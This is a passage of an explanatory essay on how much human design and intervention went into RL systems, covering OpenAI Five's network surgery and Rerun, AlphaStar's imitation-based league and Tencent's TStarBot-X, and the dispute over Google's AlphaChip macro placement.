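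OpenAI tried new hyperparameter values on the main training run, keeping some and reversing others, because it could not afford the usual separate test runs at full scale. In the last days before The International, the Dota world championship, in August 2018, team members repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. OpenAI Five lost both its games there. Berner and colleagues include the learning rate changes in an appendix titled "Bloopers" and conclude that people under time pressure should not set hyperparameters.

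The team had used a similar approach with an earlier program for one-against-one Dota. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) credits that program's rapid progress at that year's tournament to self-play combined with "small amounts of 'coaching'". After a professional beat the program on Monday with an unusual set of items, the team added that set to the program's training. On Wednesday, the newest version was excellent except in the opening, so the team used Monday's version for that part of the game. They finished joining the two versions 20 minutes before the next opponent arrived.

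### How surgery works

During training, OpenAI kept adding observations, letting the network make decisions that had been scripted, and enlarging the network, while Valve released new versions of Dota 2. Any of these changes can leave a trained network with the wrong number of inputs or outputs. The usual remedy is to start training again from random weights. In June 2018, Irpan (2018) doubted that there was time for many such attempts before The International, unless OpenAI could continue training its existing bots.

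OpenAI's solution was surgery, which alters a partly trained network so that it behaves as before and can keep learning. The simplest case is adding a unit to a layer. Suppose that a tiny network has one input x = 2 and one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by 3 to get 6. The output multiplies this by 0.5, giving 3. Now add a second hidden unit with a random incoming weight of 0.7, so that its value is 1.4, and an outgoing weight of 0:

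output = 0.5 × 6 + 0 × 1.4 = 3

The larger network gives the same answer as the original for every input. It can also learn to use the new unit. Because the unit's value is 1.4 rather than zero, a small change in its outgoing weight affects the output, so training will move the weight away from zero if the unit is useful.

Random outgoing weights would add noise to a network that plays well. The resulting bad play would produce large corrections, which could destroy what the network had learned. The incoming weights do need to be random, because new units that start out identical would receive identical updates and never learn to do different things.

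For a full surgery, the team did the following:

1. It built the new network and copied the old weights into it.
2. It gave new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. If the change added an observation, it set the weights leading from that observation to zero, so that the network ignored it at first.
3. It made the same alteration to the stored older versions, since these still served as opponents.
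4. It restarted the run with a learning rate of zero for several hours. During this time the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, collected fresh statistics for the new network.
5. It turned learning back on. If the change affected the game or the available actions, the team usually introduced it into a growing share of training games, from 0% up to 100%.

Dead heroes can pay gold to return to the game immediately, which is called buyback. At first, a script decided when to do this. When the team gave the network control of buyback in every game at once, it used the action badly, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to the bad buybacks. Introducing the change gradually avoided this problem. If the rating still fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

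Some changes did not allow an exact copy. When the team expanded the network's memory, a component called an LSTM, from 2,048 to 4,096 units, the trick with zero weights did not work because an LSTM feeds its output back into itself. The team instead used small random weights, testing different sizes to find the largest that did not noticeably lower the program's rating. Surgery also could not easily remove anything, so old observations stayed in the network with constant values. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that surgery cannot convert a network into an arbitrary different design.

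Some faulty surgeries produced no error message. They "failed silently", as a team member put it in nadipity's thread, and the program began to behave strangely after a restart.

Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated part of the work. Their program traces which weights each input affects, compares the old and new networks, and identifies which weights to copy. They tested it by adding 12 observations per hero to the network that had played OG. It transferred 98.68% of the weights, and the faster of two methods took 38 seconds on a laptop processor. People still had to decide which observations to add, and the paper calls knowing what to keep "a complicated task that requires human labor and expertise".

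### The published list of changes

Berner and colleagues list the date of each major change, the number of training iterations completed by then, and the size of the network. These are some of the entries:

| Date | Change | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2018 | Start of the run | 43.4 million |
| August 17 | New version of Dota 2 (7.19) | 43.6 million |
| August 18 | One courier per team; removal of "cheating" observations | 43.8 million |
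| August 26 | Doubling of the LSTM | 156.7 million |
| October 3 | New observation: when the monster Roshan will reappear | 16 more weights |
| December 14 | Network takes control of buyback, among other changes | 157.7 million |
| December 20 | New version of Dota 2 (7.20) | 157.7 million |
| April 5, 2019 | New version of Dota 2 (7.21) | 158.5 million |

The courier change, for example, began with complaints from Dota fans. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in July, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, and the constant deliveries allowed OpenAI Five to keep attacking when human players would have had to retreat. Fans said this was not the real game, so the team switched to a single, vulnerable courier less than a week before The International. The team expected the change to weaken the program temporarily, and nothing in the training run would have prompted it without people in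 charge.

The April entry came eight days before the match against OG. Without surgery, the team could not have trained a strong program on the new version in time.

The list has 15 entries after the start, but the team performed "over twenty" surgeries according to the main text. Several entries combine changes, which may explain the difference, since counting each change separately gives 25. Raiman and colleagues put the number of surgeries at 18 in one place and 20 in others. Early changes may also be missing from the list. In August 2018, OpenAI wrote that the current version had been training since June 9 and had been through six major revisions, but the paper's list starts on June 30 and has no changes before August 17. The version that played in early August may have come from a separate run, but OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy.

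The paper's list of changes intentionally excludes reverted surgeries and small changes to rewards and scripts. The paper discloses this work only in part, mentioning "many unsuccessful surgery attempts" without describing them.

Between August 26 and December 20, the run advanced by about 960 iterations a day, but between January 23 and April 5 it advanced by only about 120 a day. The list shows no changes between the latter two dates, but the team was still at work and reported unstable training and last-minute reverts. The most likely explanation for the slowdown is that the team discarded a lot of training, though larger batches or fewer machines may account for some of it. Overall, OpenAI Five trained for 180 days in a 296-day period, and Berner and colleagues attribute the gap to restarts and reverts.

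### Rerun

After the public games, the team trained Rerun from random weights, without surgery, using the final versions of OpenAI Five's game environment, observations, rewards, scripts and network design. The team changed four hyperparameters during the run, on a schedule based on what it had learned from OpenAI Five.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time | ten months | about two months |
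| Computation for updating the network | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
| Major changes to network or game | 15 listed, "over twenty" in the text | none listed |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation done in a day by a computer that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The figure for OpenAI Five covers training up to the OG match.

The paper says Rerun began on May 18, 2019, but gives two end dates, June 12 in the main text and July 12 in an appendix. The June date must be a mistake, because the run would have lasted 25 days, rather than the 55 days given by the July date, and the paper says it took two months and included a change of settings on day 42.

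By the end, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and still improving. It did not play a professional team, so the evidence for its strength comes from games against its predecessor. OpenAI Five had leveled off at a lower skill despite using about five times as much computation, which suggests that repeated surgery lowers performance.

Later research offers a possible explanation. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that RL programs tend to rely too much on their early experience, and that periodically resetting part of the network improves them. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that programs trained with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, can become worse at learning when their environment changes. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in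 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now attribute the problem less to early overfitting than to measurable faults inside the network, such as units that have stopped responding. OpenAI Five spent months training on outdated versions of its task, which would have exposed it to such problems, but nobody appears to have tested the program for them.

Rerun involved some human intervention. One of the items OpenAI had added in November 2018, the Divine Rapier, drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. Once Rerun's heroes began to use it, the program got worse. The team repeated the experiment with the item banned, and the rating kept rising. OpenAI Five had not had this problem, perhaps because its heroes were already sharing their rewards fully when the item was added. The order in which the team made these changes had apparently mattered, although nobody had planned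 it that way. The team reported this only in the appendix and did not specify whether the two months include the failed attempt.

### What the compute totals leave out

Berner and colleagues say that the figure of 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five deserves "a large grain of salt", for a reason that applies to many published figures. Subtracting 150 from it therefore gives an unreliable estimate of the compute used for discovery, at 620 petaflop/s-days or about four-fifths of the total.

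Researchers usually count only the computation used in the final training run and leave out false starts and small experiments. Surgery makes it unclear where the final run begins. Suppose a team uses 300 units of computation training a network on an old version of a game and another 150 after the game changes. If it keeps the old network through surgery, the final run has used 450 units. If it starts again from random weights, the final run has used 150. Two projects that used the same amount of computation could therefore publish totals that differ by a factor of three.

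Both of OpenAI's totals also count only the work of updating the network, which made up about 30% of the cost of a run. They leave out playing the training games, which cost about twice as much. The omission affects both OpenAI Five and Rerun, so it should not distort the ratio between them much.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a more complete account of another project, adding up the computation behind Moshi, a speech model, including the runs that failed. Failed runs used around a tenth of the development compute in total, and ablations used around another tenth. Only four of the 1,472 failed runs used more than one GPU-year, compared with 13 of the 80 ablations. Most failures therefore used little compute. They may have taken more human attention than that suggests, since somebody usually has to find out why a run failed, but the study does not measure this. OpenAI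 has published no comparable count for Dota 2, and no record of the hours people worked.

### Discovery by people, execution by machine

Berner and colleagues say OpenAI could not have skipped the ten months and trained Rerun straight away. The final code, game settings and hyperparameters came from the first run, and without them "it would not be possible to train Rerun". This is convincing, because the buyback problem, the missing observations and the plan for changing the settings all emerged while a program was training. Comparing the first run with Rerun also gives a rough limit on how much time the project could have saved if the team had made its discoveries instantly.

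The list of contributors also suggests, though only crudely, that Rerun took much less work than the first run. It names 14 people who developed and trained OpenAI Five. Seven of them ran Rerun, and those seven also carried out all the ablations and wrote the paper.

Still, four-fifths is an unreliable estimate of the share that went into discovery. It may be too high, because surgery may have slowed OpenAI Five's learning and some changes only responded to Valve's updates. Without surgery, however, the search would have taken longer. The team calculated that retraining for two months after each of 20 changes would have taken 40 months, though it acknowledges that it would then have made fewer changes. The four-fifths estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out reverted training, small experiments and the earlier one-against-one project, which produced its first results in March 2017.

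It took ten months of human decisions to reach the recipe, but some of that effort turned out to be unnecessary. At one stage the heroes tended to move in a single group, so the team assigned them to different parts of the map and penalized them for leaving. A later ablation showed that this had provided little benefit. The team also gradually extended how far ahead OpenAI Five valued rewards, to 14 minutes, but Rerun overtook it with a horizon of six minutes.

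The claim that the finished recipe ran with little intervention is fairly accurate. Apart from the Divine Rapier, Rerun needed only a few adjustments to its settings, most or all of them planned. It learned its strategy through self-play, as OpenAI had said of its predecessor. It still used the scripts and hand-written rewards, but nobody had to write them again.

However, that was true only for one version of the game. Unlike Go, whose rules are fixed, Dota 2 changed every few weeks as Valve updated it, and each update could require new observations, new scripts and more training. When players asked on Reddit whether OpenAI Five could stay online, team member David Farhi replied that it would fall further behind with every patch. OpenAI closed OpenAI Five to the public after four days.

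## StarCraft II: AlphaStar's human replays and designed league

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five learned their strategies through self-play, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players. DeepMind said so openly in both of its 2019 announcements. Its claim of autonomy was about a later stage of training, in a "league" of competing programs that it called "fully automated".

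In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies on a map they can only partly see. Each plays one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that there are about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step. The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's online matchmaking service and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

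### From replays to reinforcement learning

Training had two stages:

1. Imitation. A neural network learned to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The team then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. At this point it already ranked above 84% of human players.
2. Reinforcement learning. Copies of this network played one another and learned from wins and losses. They also received a penalty whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network.

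The penalty addresses an exploration problem. A program that fights well with ground units will use air units badly at first and lose, so ordinary RL teaches it to stop trying them. Random experiments will almost never produce the thousands of well-chosen steps that a good air strategy needs. The penalty keeps the program trying things that people do, even before they help it win.

The team also used human games to set goals. It summarized each replay as z, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. In many training games, the program drew a z from a human game and earned extra reward for following it. Part of this reward depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If z lists a pylon, a gateway and an assimilator, and the program builds a pylon, a forge and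 an assimilator, the distance is 1. In its matches against people, AlphaStar played without a z and chose its own strategy.

This is a form of reward shaping. Vinyals and colleagues disclose in their Methods section that choosing the statistics in z "required domain knowledge". Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar had no scripted rules for making decisions during a game.

### Why self-play goes in circles, and how the league works

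In rock-paper-scissors, a program that mostly plays rock and trains against itself will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. It beats its latest opponent every time without getting any better. StarCraft strategies can form similar loops. The team counted around 3 million trios of players in AlphaStar's league in which A usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

The usual remedy is to train against all earlier versions as well as the current one. DeepMind found this insufficient and designed a league with three roles:

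| Role | Number | Opponents | After saving a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | current main agents and past players | continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | main agents | starts again from the imitation network |
| League exploiter | 6 | all past players | has a 25% chance of starting again |

The main agents, one for each race, try to beat everyone. The exploiters look for weaknesses, which the main agents then have to fix. When choosing a past opponent B for agent A, the league normally uses a probability proportional to

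(1 − P(A beats B))<sup>p</sup>

where people choose p. Suppose p = 2 and A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A meets the three in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. It spends most of its time on the opponent it finds hardest.

People designed the roles and the formula and chose their numbers. For example, main agents spend 35% of their games on self-play, and an exploiter saves a copy once it wins more than 70% of its games or reaches a time limit. These rules contain no knowledge of StarCraft and could run a league for another game. The league's programs developed the strategies and counter-strategies.

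People also limited how fast AlphaStar could act, to make matches fair. Professional players advised on the limits, and one of them, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, co-wrote the paper. In the team's tests, removing the speed limit lowered AlphaStar's rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster program's training goes more toward fine control of its units and less toward varied strategies.

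### What happens without the human data or the exploiters

The team measured each component's contribution in a smaller experiment, with Protoss against Protoss on one map. Each row below adds something to the one before it, except the second, which involves no RL.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
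| Adding the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| Adding z | 1,540 |
| Adding main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Adding league exploiters | 1,824 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418. (The paper prints its Elo formula with *e* in place of the usual 10, so it is unclear what win rates these gaps imply.)

Without human data, the program was worse than the very easy opponent. *StarCraft II* (2017) similarly reported that standard RL programs could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent in the full game. RL from the imitation network gained only 84 points over imitation alone, while the penalty and z together added another 520. AlphaStar therefore depended on human games throughout training, not just as a starting point.

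The exploiters added 284 points. They probably mattered more for robustness than for average strength, since a measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit rose from 6% to 62%. Plain self-play scored 1,519, close to the 1,540 of the team's chosen mixture, but it forgot more. Its win rate against its toughest past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

These runs lasted only 10<sup>10</sup> steps, or about 2.3 days at the paper's reported speed of 50,000 steps per second, while the full league trained for 44 days. DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), says a system without prior knowledge has "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. The experiment makes this plausible, but the programs that failed might have succeeded with longer training.

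### The January and October versions

DeepMind first presented AlphaStar in January 2019, after it beat two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a rather different system from the one in the October paper.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Protoss against Protoss, one map | all three races, four maps |
| League training | 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent | 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent |
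| New competitors | branched off from existing ones | saved copies of 12 agents in fixed roles |
| Individual goals | such as beating one rival or building more of one unit | set by the three roles |
| View | everything visible on the map at once | through a movable camera, as for people |

Speed also contributed to AlphaStar's January wins. Korzekwa (2019) studied the matches against MaNa in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and found that AlphaStar's peak action rate in combat was higher than any he could clearly attribute to a human player. In a further game, MaNa beat a prototype that had to use the camera.

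In October, DeepMind said that, unlike in earlier work, league training was now "fully automated" and started only from imitation networks, "rather than from previously trained agents from past experiments". This implies that people had previously carried agents over from one experiment to another, and had perhaps managed parts of the league by hand. In January, DeepMind had said that the agents' goals changed during training, but not whether a person or a program changed them. Neither announcement identifies the agents that came from past experiments, so this labor is only partly disclosed.

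In the October league, "fully automated" describes the training loop. Over 44 days, a coordinating program arranged matches, saved almost 900 players and reset exploiters according to the rules. The term doesn't cover the replays, the choice of z, the rules or the design of the network, which the team had tuned by checking how well different versions imitated people. It also doesn't cover any trial leagues the team ran before settling on these rules, and Vinyals and colleagues don't report how many they ran, if any.

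The research behind AlphaStar took much longer than the training run. The paper credits 32 people with designing and building the system. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, team co-lead David Silver spoke of roughly two years of work. Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* counts almost three years of research before the win against TLO, apparently starting from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and seven more days of training before the win against MaNa. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* estimates that repeating the October run would cost an outsider about $3.2 million in computing, excluding any tuning or evaluation.

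### TStarBot-X: the same design with less computing power

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to repeat AlphaStar's method on a smaller scale. They trained only Zerg against Zerg, on one map. Their system processed training data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and generated it at about 1/73.

Tencent's team began with a close copy of AlphaStar's league. The main agent improved, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league used few kinds of units. One cause was the rule that exploiters restart from the imitation network. AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within a day or two. At Tencent's training speed, the same number of steps would have taken more than ten days, and with fewer steps the exploiters stayed too weak to be useful.

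The Tencent team made four main additions:

- Specialist starting points. The team trained six extra imitation networks, each on replays featuring a particular unit or strategy. It had tried others and kept the more competitive ones.
- Exploiters that keep their progress. Instead of always starting again, an exploiter could continue from an earlier one that was slightly weaker than the main agent.
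- Hand-written rules. Six rules told the main agent what to learn in certain situations, such as constructing a building that leads to anti-air units after seeing an enemy air unit. They acted through a penalty during training, so the program could still depart from them.
- A moving reference point. A new penalty kept each agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. The team switched this on after 42 days of a 57-day run, and progress sped up noticeably.

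The last of these was a human intervention midway through a run, which Han and colleagues disclose, calling its timing an empirical choice. In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters and the moving reference point clearly helped, while the rules made a small difference. The finished program won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players, though it played without AlphaStar's camera restriction.

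### Scale or missing expertise?

Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method cannot succeed with so much less computation. The problem with the exploiters supports this conclusion, because resetting an exploiter only works if it can recover quickly.

The two systems differed in more than computation. Tencent's imitation network was weaker than DeepMind's, which Tencent's team attributes to its smaller size and to using only Zerg-against-Zerg replays. AlphaStar also divided its computation among three races, so the ratios per race were closer to 1/10 and 1/24. Zerg-against-Zerg games may themselves encourage narrow play, since the Tencent team found only four kinds of unit in AlphaStar's games of this type.

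DeepMind released pseudocode, network details and settings, but Han and colleagues found very little about how to prepare the replays. Their first imitation network beat the game's "elite" built-in opponent in 68% of games. Showing the network fewer examples of very common actions and more of rare ones raised this to 85%, close to the 87% that DeepMind reports for its network before the extra training on strong players. DeepMind may have used a similar method, or its larger network may have performed well without one.

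Nobody appears to have tested the two explanations separately, for instance by running DeepMind's code with Tencent's resources. Scale probably explains why the resets failed, but it can't explain the whole gap. At this smaller scale, human design made up for some of the missing computation, much as knowledge of Go did in KataGo.

### Later attempts without human replays

No published program seems to have reached Grandmaster level in the full game yet through RL without human replays. The programs in *Two-Bridge* (2026) learned from scratch, but on a small StarCraft II map built for research.

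Human data was not necessary in Generals.io, a simpler strategy game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a week on four GPUs with no human games, no league and no reward except for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier program that Straka and Schmid built for the same game used human games, a league and additional rewards, but reached only the top 25.

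People still had to make the game learnable. A program that moves at random almost never captures a distant enemy base, so it gets no useful signal. The team therefore placed the two bases two to six squares apart at first and moved them further apart in five stages. A Generals.io player has at most 4,761 choices per turn, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> for AlphaStar, so the same approach may not be enough for StarCraft II.

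Human data can also make a program's strategies more varied without making it much stronger. *AlphaDefect* (2026) reports this for the card game Slay the Spire 2, comparing a program trained partly on situations that human players had reached with a version trained without them.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave AI coding agents a description of StarCraft II, access to the game and an empty file, but no replays. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs, which each played 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, and won 16, 5 and 12 of them. These programs do not learn by RL, and the study did not test them against people. The model was presumably trained on a good deal of writing about StarCraft, so its programs may still draw on human knowledge of the game.

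## Chip layout: the dispute over Google's placement system

Google presented an RL system for chip layout in 2020 and named it AlphaChip in 2024. Outside researchers who tested it found that older methods did better. Google and these researchers still disagree about whether the algorithm is weak or the tests left out work that it depends on. AlphaChip's performance is harder to judge than that of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaStar, which played games with a clear winner, because chip layout has several competing measures of quality and companies keep their newest designs secret.

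### The task and the claim

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros that leave room for the cells and keep the wires short. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which a human designer proposes a layout, waits up to 72 hours for commercial design software to evaluate it, and revises it, often for months.

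In Google's system, an RL agent places the macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. It learns through PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. Its reward is zero until it has placed the last macro, and then it is the negative of

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. People choose the weights λ and γ. To estimate the length of a wire, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points the wire must connect and adds the rectangle's width and height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

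The score is a proxy for a chip's speed, power use and area, which are what designers care about. Only the design software can measure these properly, and it is far too slow for an agent that needs tens of thousands of examples, so Mirhoseini's team wanted a score that a computer could calculate in milliseconds.

Google's paper on its placement system appeared in *Nature* in June 2021. According to its abstract, in under six hours the method "automatically generates chip floorplans" that match or beat human ones "in all key metrics". An earlier Google Research announcement, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasted the method with others that "require human experts in the loop".

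The evidence came from five blocks of one Google TPU. The company's own designers had already laid out each block. AlphaChip's wires were shorter on three blocks and about 0.3% longer on the other two. On all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the human one. But the total delay of all late signals was worse in AlphaChip's layout on three blocks, including one where it was 170 nanoseconds against 98. "Superior or comparable" fairly describes most of these results, but not "all key metrics". The paper does not report how many hours the designers worked, or how much of their "months" was taken up by waiting and by changes to the chip itself.

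### What people and other programs supplied

The six hours cover only the last stage of training, on the block the agent has to place. Before that, the team pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 other TPU blocks, which they had "carefully selected" to cover a range of functions and sizes. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, calls it misleading to leave out the pre-training time. That seems too harsh, since Mirhoseini and colleagues disclosed the 48 hours and the same pre-training can be used for many later blocks, but their abstract gives only the six-hour figure.

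Several other parts of the process do not involve RL:

| Work outside the RL | In the 2021 paper | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 20 blocks | described | trained network released in 2024, but not the blocks |
| Grouping millions of cells into a few thousand clusters | described, with settings | code released in 2022 |
| Starting positions from commercial software, used to adjust the clusters | not mentioned | documented in June 2022 |
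| Conventional optimizer that positions the clusters | described, with settings | released only as a compiled program |
| Weights in the proxy cost | λ = 0.01, γ = 0.01 | released code used 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Finishing step that adjusts the layout for production | described | replaced by a faster method |
| Choice among finished layouts | not described | number of layouts adopted for some chips |

Before training begins, a program groups the standard cells into clusters so that the agent can evaluate layouts quickly. Google's code adjusted those clusters using starting positions from a rough layout made by commercial software. Critics were most suspicious of this step, which they thought might give the agent hints about where to put the macros. In early tests, a team at the University of California, San Diego, found that the starting positions improved some results by up to 10%.

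Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that those tests had placed all the components at one spot, which produced useless clusters. When they skipped the adjustment on a TPU block, estimated wirelength fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. The San Diego team later repeated its own experiment with newer code and also found no benefit from the adjustment. Google's team disclosed this step late, but it probably mattered little.

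Much less is public about how engineers choose among outputs. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive TPU generations. They also recall working "for a long time" to earn the TPU team's trust. Engineers evidently decided block by block whether to use AlphaChip's layout. Google has never reported how many runs it made for each block, or how many layouts its engineers rejected. Markov suggests Google may have made many attempts with different settings and kept the best, but this is speculation.

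There is a good reason to generate several layouts and compare them, because proxy cost is a poor guide to which of two good layouts will make the better chip. The San Diego team took 30 of the system's better layouts for one design and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking after the design software had finished. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, the rankings agree on a share of pairs equal to

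(1 + τ) / 2

For final wirelength τ was 0.402, so the layout with the lower proxy cost also had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For the slowest signal τ was 0.051, which gives 53%, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this study because it covered a single design and left out layouts with a high proxy cost. Including bad layouts would probably raise the correlation, but engineers have to choose among the good ones. *DiversePlace* (2026), which presents a later placement program motivated by the same problem, describes RL for macro placement as "inherently proxy-driven" and recommends keeping a varied set of candidates to test in later stages of design.

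### The critics' tests

The main rival to AlphaChip in these tests is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with a complete layout, makes random changes, such as swapping two macros, and keeps every improvement. To avoid getting stuck on a layout that no single change would improve, it also accepts some changes for the worse, but less and less often as the run goes on.

Mirhoseini and colleagues had tried simulated annealing in 2021. They ran it for 18 hours with 80 combinations of settings and random seeds, and the best layouts had 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's. A second group at Google then added two kinds of move to annealing and gave it a better starting layout. By Markov's account, this version typically beat RL in less time. Google declined to publish the second group's study. Goldie and colleagues write that an internal committee found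 the study's conclusions unsupported, and that they themselves gave the committee simple scripts that produced much better RL results.

The San Diego researchers ran the first detailed outside test. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used Google's released code and reconstructed two components that Google had supplied only in compiled form. They tested Google's system on three public processor designs with 133 to 324 macros, adapted to two manufacturing processes. The comparisons included layouts by human experts, annealing and a commercial program from Cadence. The team ran every layout through the same commercial software to measure the resulting chip. According to Markov, Cadence's program did best, annealing came second and Google's system third.

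In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined the two studies, without doing new experiments, and concluded that Google's system lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. He argues that an isolated mistake is unlikely to explain this result because two teams with different code and test cases both reached it.

The two studies are not fully independent. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov co-wrote the internal Google study but did not disclose this in his article, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng also led the development of RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip's developers claimed it beat. The developers also have an interest in their own system. These interests are a reason to prefer tests that others can rerun, and the San Diego team published its scripts and results.

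Markov's article also repeats allegations of fraud from a lawsuit against Google. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite court testimony that the former employee who made the allegations admitted having no evidence of fraud.

### The developers' reply

Goldie and colleagues argue that Cheng's team never tested the method in the *Nature* paper. They make four main objections:

- The testers did no pre-training, so the agent had to learn each design from nothing.
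- They generated practice layouts with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, and used 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- They stopped too early. None of the four runs with published learning curves had leveled off.
- Their designs used older manufacturing processes (45 and 12 nanometers, against under 7 for the TPU blocks), for which the weights in the proxy cost probably needed adjusting.

They compare leaving out pre-training to testing a version of AlphaGo that has never seen a game of Go. In their own experiments on Ariane, a public processor design, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results that a pre-trained agent produced in six.

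The testers had a reason for leaving pre-training out. Google's instructions for its code stated in January 2022 that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper, and Google did not release a pre-trained network until 2024. Goldie and colleagues answer that the code had always supported pre-training, since pre-training just means running the code on several designs. That is true, and the team had disclosed that it used pre-training, but outsiders still had to find suitable designs and work out how to train on them.

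*Nature* investigated the paper and ran a second round of peer review. In April 2024 one of its editors wrote to the authors that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal published an addendum in September and then removed a warning it had attached to the paper a year earlier. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and the release of the pre-trained network. Markov finds the addendum inadequate because its new results come from one more secret TPU block. The investigation is evidence against serious misconduct or error, but it did not give outsiders a way to check the main comparison.

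Goldie and colleagues also report a comparison from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. A panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did. The comparison is the strongest direct evidence for the system, but license agreements prevent Google from publishing it in full.

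The other evidence is that Google's chips contain AlphaChip layouts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as field evidence. Markov suspects that Google used the layouts on unimportant blocks to promote its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project whose efficiency matters far more to Google than a paper does. Their reply is a convincing argument that the layouts are good, since Google would be unlikely to put bad ones into three generations of chips. But the same engineers might have obtained equally good layouts by using annealing instead of RL.

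### The second test

The San Diego team tried to answer the objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. The team used Google's pre-trained network, raised the number of parallel processes to 256, trained for twice as long as recommended and added designs for a 7-nanometer process. It kept 8 GPUs, citing a paper by Google researchers that recommended this setup. On Google's version of Ariane, the team's results were slightly better than those Google had published, which makes a basic mistake in running the code unlikely.

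The team then made larger test cases by joining copies of Ariane together. These are the proxy costs, where lower is better:

| Macros | RL from scratch | RL with Google's pre-training | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| 266 | 0.876 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 532 | training failed | 0.707 | 0.693 |

Pre-training made little difference on the smallest case but a large difference on the others. With 266 macros, the agent trained from scratch was 20% worse than annealing, while the pre-trained agent was less than 1% worse. (The run from scratch was also half as long, so pre-training may not explain the whole improvement.) With 532 macros, training from scratch failed three times, so anyone who tested only that version would have concluded that the algorithm could not handle large blocks. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that pre-training could change the result,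 although annealing still did better in all three comparisons.

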